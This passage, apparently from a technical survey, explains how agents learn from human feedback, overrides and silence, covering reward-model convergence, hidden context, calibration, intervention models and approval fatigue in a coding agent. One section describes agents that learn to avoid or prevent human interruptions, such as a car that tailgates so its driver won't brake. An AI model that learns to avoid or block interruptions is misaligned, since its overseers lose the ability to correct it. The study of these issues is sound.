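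Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, get a much better rate by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Under suitable conditions, the estimated weights θ̂ and the true weights θ\* satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here C is a constant, and quadrupling the number of comparisons n halves the bound. Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights and require them to sum to zero so that the weights are identifiable.

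The factor γ shrinks as the possible gap between rewards grows, because when one response wins almost every time, each comparison gives little information about the size of that gap. If the product of the limits on the features and the weights rises from 1 to 5, γ falls from 0.2 to 0.007, and the same guarantee requires almost 900 times as much data.

The bound depends on coverage through the subscript Σ, which weights errors by how much the compared responses differed in each feature. If every comparison is between two production edits or between two development edits, the production feature never differs within a pair, and the bound allows any error in its weight. If the feature differs by one unit in 1% of pairs, independently of the other features, the bound allows an error in its weight ten times as large as it would if the feature differed in every pair.

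An agent that acts on the estimates can therefore do badly even though the bound holds. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward has an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. If the agent instead lowers its estimates for actions that the data cover poorly, its loss shrinks like 1/√n.

### Learning a distribution instead of a reward

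Another approach drops the reward and treats the ideal language model as the unknown. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that there is a target model π\*, which gives each response a probability, and that people tend to prefer the response that π\* would give more often:

P(A preferred to B) = π\*(A)^γ / (π\*(A)^γ + π\*(B)^γ).

In this formula, γ controls how strongly a difference in probability affects the choice. The logarithm of π\* replaces the reward, and it has no free constant because the probabilities for each prompt must add up to one.

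The paper proves that three training methods converge to π\*, with a KL error of at most order 1/n. This is the same rate as for counting responses. For the simplest method, the bound also grows with 1/γ² and with a coefficient that measures how poorly the training responses cover those of π\*. The theorem assumes that γ is known and that π\* is in a finite list of candidate models, but in practice developers choose γ. Suppose π\* gives two responses probabilities of 80% and 20%, and γ is really 0.5. People will then prefer the likelier response 67% of the time, and if developers set γ to 1, the model will converge to 67% and 33%.

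This framework explicitly defines the target of convergence, an advance on proofs that take the reward as given. But the target is a distribution over what the model should write, not a forecast of how often a person would approve of what it wrote.

### When the truth lies outside the model

Suppose the user approves 90% of edits on ordinary days and 30% on days before a release, and the agent can't see the release calendar. If a share w of the data comes from ordinary days, the pooled approval rate is 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w), and a model trained to minimise cross-entropy converges to that rate. With equal data from both kinds of day, it learns 60%. With three responses from ordinary days for every one from before a release, it learns 75%.

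Both estimates converge, but neither is correct on any day. With equal data, ignoring which day it is adds an average of 0.2 nats of loss per response, and more data does not reduce it.

An ordinary calibration check may not reveal the problem. A model is calibrated if the user approves 75% of the edits to which it gives a 75% chance of approval. The model trained on three-to-one data passes this test on new data with the same mix. If the agent then does most of its work before releases and the mix becomes one to three, the user approves only 45% of the edits, but the model still predicts 75%.

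In general, a misspecified model converges to the best fit within its class, which for cross-entropy means the smallest KL divergence averaged over the data. The misfit can spread to forecasts that used to be correct. In the example with edit size, suppose the agent starts trying large production edits, the user approves 5% of them, and all four kinds of edit become equally common. No choice of factors in the simple logistic model fits all four approval rates. The best fit predicts approval for 98% of small development edits, 77% of large development edits, 57% of small production edits, and 8% of large production edits. The new data lower the forecast for large production edits from 24% to 8%, close to the true 5%, but push the other three forecasts about 3 points away from the true rates.

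The agent could fix this by adding a term for edits that are both large and in production. It can't do the same for release days until it has access to the calendar.

### Pooling people, aims and knowledge

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but isn't an input to the model. Examples include the release calendar, who is giving the feedback, which aim they have in mind, and momentary errors of judgement. They show that when people rate options on a scale, least-squares regression converges to the average rating across hidden contexts, much as the approval model converged to 60%.

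Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons of random pairs instead ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. Say 60% of a team's reviewers rank three versions of an edit A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but the model gives B the highest reward. This is because A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. Without version C, A would have come first.

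Borda count also ignores much of how strongly people feel. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda and average-value rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option.

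Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of values for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response whose value depends heavily on hidden context wins and loses less predictably, and the model can explain this with a larger σ. Because this spread comes from missing information about the context, it doesn't disappear as comparisons accumulate.

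Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's HH dataset, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's input didn't indicate which aim applied. They checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response over a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The cautious versions score each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated range.

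| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

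Estimating a distribution didn't help by itself, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one until the scoring became cautious. They did detect the mixture. In the mean-and-variance model, the text explained 53% of the variation in value on the combined data, against 89% and 77% on the separate sets. But a wide range shows only that something is missing, and people still have to find out what it is.

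Single approvals may not even reveal that a user's approval rate varies from day to day. A 60% approval rate fits a user who approves 90% of edits on half of all days and 30% on the rest, but it also fits one who approves 60% every day. Pairs of responses to similar edits on the same day would help distinguish the two, because they agree 70% of the time for the first user and 52% for the second. The agent should therefore record when each response came and from whom, even if it can't use that information yet.

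### Disagreement that looks like certainty

Hidden context is common in the data that developers use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot responses. Raters' preferences diverged, by the paper's definition, on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed most disagreements to things like length, format or an ambiguous request, and fewer to errors.

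Developers often keep only the majority's choice as the training label. If three of five raters prefer response A, the label is "A", and a model that fits such labels perfectly will converge to the majority vote, predicting a 100% chance that a rater prefers A when only 60% do. Training on every rater's label makes the share of raters the target again, and it made the predictions less extreme. On the first dataset, the average probability the model gave to its chosen response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters largely agreed. Yet reward models trained on all the labels still favoured one response about as strongly when raters diverged as when they agreed, so keeping the disagreement in the data was evidently not enough for these models to learn where it occurs.

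### Calibration outside the training data

Studies of reward models usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. The evaluator groups forecasts of similar confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with how often those forecasts were right, and averages the gaps.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested one early reward model on summaries of English texts. Its accuracy was 72% and its calibration error 14.5%. Translating the summaries into French, Spanish or German lowered accuracy to 66% and raised the calibration error to 20%. Translating only the source texts did little harm to accuracy and slightly improved calibration.

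They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the summaries. With moderate changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With drastic changes, confidence also collapsed, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. If this pattern holds for feedback models, their forecasts are more likely to be overconfident for a slightly unusual edit than for a bizarre one. But the evidence comes from one small model and artificial changes.

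Newer results are better but uneven. *RewardUQ* trained models on preferences labelled by AI and kept settings with a calibration error of at most 5% on held-out data from the same source. On a different benchmark, the error stayed below 10% for the two model sizes examined most closely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested a model that predicts probabilities for ordered grades. Its error on the same benchmark was 10.6%, or 5.2% with a refined training method, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. *WildReward* (2026) also predicts ordered grades, but learns them from real user interactions, which are closer to a coding agent's log of approvals. However, its calibration test checks whether the model picks the better of two benchmark responses, after two correction constants are fitted on half of that benchmark. It doesn't measure how well the model predicts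 the users' own reactions.

Calibration can also fail because the system producing the responses changes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that models estimating whether a partial solution to a problem will succeed consistently overestimated success, especially when a weaker model was solving the problem. These models predict correctness, not human feedback, but a feedback model faces the same difficulty whenever developers update the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that as a language model improves during training, its reward scores shift and corrections fitted to earlier versions stop working.

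After each major update, a coding agent would therefore need fresh responses to edits that the new version proposes. Checking a single 75% forecast to within 5 percentage points takes about 288 such responses.

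## What do overrides and silence reveal?

A coding agent that waits for the user to approve or reject each edit gets a response to every proposal. When the agent works on its own and the user can only step in, most edits get no response, and the few overrides are harder to interpret than a click on "reject".

Whether a user overrides an edit depends on whether she is watching and whether she thinks it worth acting, not just on how strongly she disapproves. She may dislike a variable name but leave it alone because fixing it isn't worth a minute of her time. She may also take over an edit she has no objection to because she would rather write that function herself. An override also hides how the agent's edit would have turned out, because the agent never finishes it.

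### Attention and willingness

Suppose the user watches 30% of the agent's edits of a certain kind and overrides 20% of the ones she watches. Then

override rate = attention × willingness = 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

The agent's log contains only the product of how often the user watches and how often she overrides what she sees. An override rate of 6% also fits a user who watches everything and overrides 6% of it, or one who watches 10% and overrides 60% of what she sees. More data will make the 6% more precise, but can't distinguish between these explanations.

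The difference matters when her attention changes. If she starts watching 90% of the edits, the override rate triples to 18%, although her opinion of them hasn't changed. Unequal attention can also reverse a comparison. If she watches 80% of production edits and overrides 10% of those, but watches only 10% of development edits and overrides 60% of those, she overrides 8% of all production edits and 6% of all development edits. The agent would conclude that she objects more often to production edits.

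Inattention also makes silence weaker evidence. Suppose an edit is equally likely to be good or bad, and the user overrides 80% of the bad edits she sees and 5% of the good ones. If she watches everything, silence raises the chance that the edit is good from 50% to 83%. If she watches 30% of the time, silence raises it only to 56%.

The agent needs another source of data to separate her attention from her willingness to interrupt. It could log whether the edit was on her screen, though an open window doesn't prove that she read it. An approval prompt gets her attention, but refusing a proposal takes less effort than interrupting work in progress, so her refusal rate may overstate her willingness to interrupt.

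The agent could also insert harmless test edits so plainly wrong that she would override any she noticed. Her override rate for those edits would equal her attention. If she overrides 30 out of 100, her attention is between about 21% and 39% with 95% confidence, which puts her willingness to override ordinary edits between 15% and 29%. As with the test items for label reliability, this works only if she treats the test edits like any others.

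### Stepping in when an action is bad enough

In robotics, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models willingness to intervene in more detail. It assumes that a supervisor compares the robot's action with the one she would take herself. She intervenes with probability β (for example, 0.95) if hers is better by more than a margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. She may judge actions by a higher standard than she can meet, since it is often easier to spot a mistake than to correct it.

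Their method bases the reward on when the human intervenes. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid takeovers. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a car that copied her would learn to brake hard, while a car trained on the −1 would learn to avoid that situation.

In simulation, the timing of interventions was more useful than the corrections themselves. In one experiment, a supervisor helped train a two-legged robot to walk, though she could reach only about 20% of the reference score herself. The robot reached 103% when she intervened according to the model and 19% when she intervened at random. A method that imitated her corrections reached 12%. After about 20 minutes, a real robot arm with a human operator also learned to insert a peg in every trial.

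Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one. It involves two policies, the one the supervisor acts on and the one she judges by. The shortfall is at most that of the better of these two, plus

δε / (1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the robot's choices differ from theirs and γ is the weight on future rewards. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 2, on a scale where the highest possible total is 100. A supervisor who tolerates small errors leaves them uncorrected, and they add up.

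The proof requires β above one half, which excludes the user who watches 30% of the time. In the model, the probabilities of overriding a bad step and a good step add up to one, so a supervisor who catches only 30% of bad steps would have to interrupt 70% of good ones. Even with β = 0.95, she would interrupt 5% of good steps, and over 99% of flawless 100-step runs would contain an override. A related weakness is that the reward scores an unwatched action as highly as one the supervisor saw and accepted.

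### Effort and expectations

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add two things that affect whether a person steps in: how much effort it takes, and what she expects the robot to do. They assume that she has to decide before she sees the robot's next action. If she has a particular action of her own in mind, the probability that she intervenes is

Φ(value of her action − value she expects from the robot − c),

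where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is the effort of intervening. People are more likely to step in when a robot rushes towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because the expected loss is larger.

If her own action is 2 units better than what she expects, she intervenes 84% of the time when c = 1 and 16% of the time when c = 3. The coding agent's user might need one keypress to stop an edit in her editor but half an hour to stop one on a remote server. She could therefore override far more often in the editor, even if she objects equally to both edits.

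Only the total inside the brackets matters, so a user who trusts the agent more can look exactly like one who finds it harder to step in. MILE doesn't estimate c from the data. In the simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted c to keep interventions below 30%.

MILE also learns from moments when the person doesn't intervene, since this suggests that she expected the robot to do well enough. It trains one neural network to choose actions and another to represent her expectations, and adjusts both so that together they predict when she will intervene.

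In a user study, ten people supervised a robot arm whose task was to fit an octagonal block through a hole. They intervened 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted the interventions better than a neural network that classified them directly, and better than a rule that always predicted "no intervention", which would be right 60–70% of the time. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

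### Planning around an override rate

A system can estimate how often people step in, and plan accordingly, without explaining why they do. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, call this rate the override propensity, p. Their framework, Flip-Team, uses it to decide whether a human or an autopilot should be in control.

Let D be the amount by which human control would reduce the cost of the rest of the task. Taking over costs the human h, and a request by the autopilot to hand over costs a. If the human tries to override without such a request, she succeeds with probability p, so trying is better than doing nothing when pD > h. An agreed handover costs h + a but always succeeds, so it is better than an override attempt when (1 − p)D > a. An override is therefore the best choice only when D lies between h/p and a/(1 − p).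 Such values exist only if

p ≥ h / (h + a).

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If p = 0.7, an override is best when D is between 0.43 and 0.67. If p = 0.3, an override is never best, and the autopilot should ask to hand over once D exceeds 0.5.

Banik and Hovakimyan propose two ways to estimate p. One repeats the task many times and, for each time step, divides the number of overrides by the number of opportunities. The other is the constant-step update discussed earlier. With a smoothing factor of 0.9, its estimate for a supervisor whose true propensity is 0.7 would be below the 0.6 threshold about 17% of the time by chance.

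The estimators also don't match the plan. In the planning equations, p is the probability that a takeover happens once the human has decided to make one. The frequency estimator counts overrides among all steps where the autopilot was in control and hadn't asked to hand over, including steps where the human saw no reason to intervene. For the user who watches 30% of edits and overrides 20% of those, the estimator converges to 6%, but p should be 30% if inattention is all that stops her from overriding.

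The paper's experiment tests neither estimator. It simulates a drone descending to a target height, with p set by hand to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 in successive phases and given to the planner. The average cost was 40.5 with Flip-Team, 43.2 with constant human control and 45.6 with constant autopilot control. Flip-Team therefore reduced the cost by 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion reports 35% and 47%. No human took part, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibration against real operators to future work.

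### What people did when a robot stalled

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with what people do. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

To score the robot's behaviour, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function, which estimates how close the robot is to success. Before a takeover, this value had typically stopped rising or had started to fall. This pattern held for every participant and every task. Relative to the best available action, the actions at the moments of takeover had nearly the same value as the others, which suggests that people were reacting to a lack of recent progress rather than to single bad actions.

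They then built a model in which an intervention becomes likely when the value has risen by less than a threshold over the last k steps. It predicted takeovers in data not used for fitting better than a model based on single actions did.

| Model | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Single bad actions | 11.4% | 44.9% |
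| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The single-action model still beats chance, so bad actions seem to carry some information. When the progress model predicts a takeover, it is wrong more than four times out of five, so most of the pauses would be unnecessary if an agent paused at every warning.

The result may also partly reflect the participants' instructions. According to the study, they intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and they may have been told to do so.

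The corrections were often poor. A typical human correction left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in human demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers moved the robot further from success. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. Some people were also pursuing a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the other side.

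An agent that treats an override as a demonstration of the right action will learn many wrong actions. Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the steps the human controls, which makes corrections hints about what to try. It keeps a separate value estimate without the bonus, because otherwise the robot would learn to value the failures that led to the takeover. RLIF instead ignores the quality of the correction and penalises the step before it.

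Four people then supervised six learning methods on two of the simulated tasks. Q-OIL achieved the highest success rates, while RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. The six methods ranked in the same order under simulated supervisors that followed the progress model as under the human supervisors, but not under simulated supervisors that followed the other two models.

The behavior of eight experienced operators of simulated arms doesn't show how programmers behave. But it would hardly be surprising if the coding agent's user tolerated three failed attempts to fix a test and took over at the fourth.

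### What this does to convergence proofs

The convergence proofs for counting assume that the user's response depends only on the situation and the agent's action, not on what happened earlier. Suppose instead that the user takes over 40% of the time when the agent has been stuck for several attempts and 4% of the time otherwise, whatever the agent does next. If the agent is stuck on a quarter of its edits, the override rate is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4% = 13%. After an update that leaves it stuck on only 5% of edits, the rate falls to 5.8%, even though the user hasn't changed.

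The counts would still converge to 13% if the agent kept behaving in the same way. But this limit depends partly on the agent's behaviour, which changes as it learns. If the agent never settles on a policy, its override rate may never converge.

The proofs apply again if the agent's description of the situation includes whatever the user is reacting to. The theorem by Brennan and colleagues, for example, allows any definition of a situation, as long as situations keep arising independently and with fixed probabilities. That condition is doubtful when one situation is "stuck for three attempts", because the agent's behaviour determines how often it arises. The strong law still applies to each situation separately, provided the situation keeps arising and the user's response probabilities in it stay fixed.

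A fuller description also needs more data. Recording whether each of the last five edits made progress multiplies the number of situations by 32. A single count of attempts since the last success needs much less data, but it helps only if the user responds to that count.

A user's response can also depend on earlier edits, which makes it hard to tell which edit caused it. Suppose the user stays silent through four bad edits, then loses patience and takes over after a sound fifth one. If each response is credited to the latest edit, the log will show four silences for bad edits and one override for a good one.

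### How overrides change what the agent learns

Because an override cuts an action short, the agent sees outcomes only for the actions that the user lets finish. Suppose the agent starts 100 database migrations, the user stops 20, and 76 of the remaining 80 succeed. The success rate for finished migrations is 95%, but without the overrides, the rate for all 100 could have been anywhere from 76% to 96%. If the user is good at spotting dangerous migrations, the 95% figure makes the agent's proposals look safer than they were. Running the stopped migrations on a copy of the database would supply some of the missing outcomes.

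Overrides also affect agents that learn from a separate reward. An agent that receives less reward when people interrupt it may learn to avoid situations in which they do so. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) restates this condition as a requirement that the agent learn a policy that would be optimal if there were no further interruptions.

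Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already has this property. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, needs a small change to have it. Both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent gets to take it, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action that actually occurs, which may be the human's.

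Suppose a deployment script leads to a point where the agent's best next action is worth 10, but half the time the user takes over and takes an action worth 2 under the agent's reward function. Ignoring immediate rewards and discounting, Q-learning values the script at 10 and Sarsa values it at 6. If another script is worth 8 and never prompts a takeover, the Sarsa agent learns to use that one and so avoids the user's interventions. The modified version of Sarsa removes this bias by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own uninterrupted policy.

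The convergence guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so people can't interrupt it every time. In one scheme that El Mhamdi and colleagues describe, the agent explores with probability c/log t at step t, and an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c′/log t. With both constants equal to 1, the agent explores without interruption on about 2% of occasions at step 1,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. That is enough for convergence, but it is unsuitable for actions such as deleting a production database, because the agent would sometimes carry them out. Their model also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible damage.

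When several agents learn together, making each one safely interruptible on its own is not enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car reaches its destination faster if Adam doesn't brake, so it learns to tailgate him. For agents that learn only about their own actions, the remedy is to detect interruptions and remove the affected experiences from the training data. If several coding agents work on the same files, each would need to detect when a person had overridden another.

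These theorems concern convergence to the best policy for the agent's reward. A feedback model, by contrast, has to predict overrides. One system can both learn that policy and predict overrides if its feedback model counts overrides and its Q-learner ignores them. But if the system then plans around the predicted overrides, as the delivery robot does, it is adapting to interruptions again. Whether it should accept an override it expects to be a mistake is a separate question.

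### Learning what silence means

TAMER skips moments without feedback, and Advise also treats them as uninformative about whether an action was right. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) try to work out what each trainer's silence means. Some trainers praise good actions and ignore bad ones, so their silence suggests the action was wrong, while others respond only to mistakes, so their silence suggests it was right.

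Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action she thinks is right and with probability μ₋ after one she thinks is wrong. Therefore

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

A trainer who mostly gives praise, with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, is silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, an action she met with silence has a 14% chance of being right. For a trainer who mostly criticises, with μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, the chance is 86%. When μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

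SABL requires the trainer's strategy as an input, but an extended version, I-SABL, infers it. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, I-SABL can compare how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there, and use the comparison to interpret the trainer's silence in other situations.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions online with people who trained an animated dog to chase rats. The dog had to learn which of four directions to run in for each of twelve starting points. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. This advantage didn't come from interpreting silence, because SABL assumed that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal. In the second study, which is a better test of whether interpreting silence helps, I-SABL learned the whole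 task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

A grid-world simulation shows what happens when the assumed strategy is wrong. The table gives the average number of steps each algorithm needed to identify the behaviour the trainer wanted.

| Simulated trainer | SABL, assuming equal silence | SABL, assuming mostly praise | SABL, assuming mostly criticism | I-SABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually responds to both right and wrong actions | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
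| Mostly praises | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs | 69 |
| Mostly criticises | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 | 76 |

Ignoring silence made learning two to four times slower when the trainer was often silent, but interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning. If a designer doesn't know the user's habits and can't infer them, ignoring silence is the safer choice.

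Those habits are hard to guess in advance. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions from the two studies. In 125 of them the trainer mostly praised, in 93 she usually responded to both right and wrong actions, in 6 she mostly criticised, and in 3 she rarely responded. Many of these trainers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour is the usual method. When paid online workers trained the same dog, 85% of sessions had responses to both right and wrong actions.

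Few trainers in these experiments mostly criticised, but a coding agent's user can only criticise or stay silent if the interface's only button is "stop". The trainers were also there to train the dog, whereas a programmer may be working in another window. If she pays attention 30% of the time and mostly praises when she does, μ₊ and μ₋ rise from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.73 and 0.97, and the chance that an action was right, given her silence, rises from 14% to 44%.

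I-SABL can learn these higher values without separating how much of her silence comes from inattention and how much from unwillingness, as long as her attention stays the same. If she watches closely in the morning and hardly at all in the afternoon, a single pair of values will give the wrong interpretation of her silence at both times.

A designer can also influence what silence means. Zhang and colleagues report that, in an experiment, Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the agent would take silence as positive and others that it would take silence as negative. The instructions changed how the trainers used silence, and the agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the way they had been told it would. A coding agent could tell its user that it will count any edit she leaves in place for a day as approved, but this helps only if she looks at the edits.

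## What if the person's feedback changes while it is being learned?

A user's feedback can change when she is told how the agent will interpret her silence, but it can also change without anyone intending it. In her first weeks with a coding agent, she learns which mistakes it makes and starts refusing edits she once let through. After fifty approval prompts in an afternoon, she reads them less carefully, and after months without an accident, she may stop reading them altogether. As the agent improves, she may also expect more of it and be disappointed by edits she would have welcomed months earlier.

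Learning, tiredness, trust and rising expectations can all change the person's feedback profile, but the agent should respond to each differently. Her recent answers are better evidence than her old ones if she has learned something, but worse if she is tired, and tiredness wears off overnight. Trust may change how often she checks on the agent without changing her opinions. Rising expectations are a response to the agent's own behaviour, so her profile will change again whenever that behaviour does.

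### Judging an agent by its own record

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced COACH, tested whether people judge an action against what the agent usually does. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. The new experiment checked whether some people would praise the same action that others would punish, a difference tiredness can't explain.

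Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward). The dog made three scripted trips. The first two differed between groups, and the researchers had told each group to expect a "bad", "alright" or "good" dog to match. On the third trip, every group saw the dog avoid the green squares but take a longer detour than necessary.

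| First two trips | Mean feedback on the first step of the third trip | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest safe path | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour if the dog had done worse before and to punish it otherwise. This is evidence against an assumption shared by TAMER, Advise and SABL, that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

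The advantage, which COACH uses as its model of feedback, has an exact definition:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from s onward. Suppose a bug fix is worth 2 on its own, 6 with a test, and 10 with a test and a rollback plan. The tested fix has an advantage of about +4 if the agent almost always submits the bare fix, but about −4 once the agent almost always includes both extras. If the agent includes both in a share p of cases and neither in the rest, the advantage is 4 − 8p, so a user who approves whatever has a positive advantage would start rejecting the tested fix when p passes one half.

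The experiment supports this model only in part. The detour's advantage was zero for people who had seen nothing else, yet their feedback averaged −18.3. The model also predicts that feedback on the detour will be harshest when people have already seen the dog take the shortest path, but the group that saw the same detour three times was at least as harsh. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of correction. People's standards evidently depend on the agent's record, though not exactly as the formula implies.

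COACH doesn't estimate the person's feedback at all. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly after each feedback signal f:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes the action and α is a step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If f equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the slope of the expected long-term reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The same holds if f equals Q.

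This result concerns the agent's policy, and it requires a trainer whose feedback tracks the advantage correctly. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that she would have to "peer inside" the learner to do that. A real trainer has to guess the policy from the behavior she sees. Feedback also doesn't necessarily become more informative as the agent learns. At the optimum, the actions the agent usually takes have an advantage of zero, so a perfect agent gets no praise. A feedback model that doesn't account for why the praise stopped could wrongly predict that the trainer is indifferent to those actions.

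A demonstration on a wheeled robot shows how that mistake leads to bad decisions. A trainer used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one reward for staying, and the robot drove forward. One reward was less than TAMER predicted, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for driving. The trainer was indeed giving less praise, but staying had not become a worse action. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports.

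Another way to handle shifting standards is to compare only responses given close together. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn three games. It takes ten consecutive ratings at a time, covering about five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons, counting ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale as ties. If a person's standard rises by 20 points over a session, it changes little within five seconds, so it affects both ratings in a comparison almost equally and mostly cancels out. When the ratings were high quality, this method worked better than fitting a reward model to the raw numbers.

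But like other comparisons, these don't show whether the person would approve of any of the options. The evidence for drift is also weak. Ji and Chen plot similar stretches of play that one person rated very differently. Drift would produce such differences, but so would careless rating.

### What users of coding agents do

Larger numbers come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its original default mode, it asks users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and that "approval fatigue" sets in as people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

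If the two figures measure the same thing, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of prompts changed too, since by June about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans give people more to disagree with, but the contrast suggests that an agent shouldn't assume a user who pays little attention to one kind of prompt pays little attention to all of them.

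Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate could also come from users who read every prompt. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approvals with this profile carry almost no information. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous and the user approves all the safe ones. Her approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.83% early in a session, but only to 0.95% late in a session.

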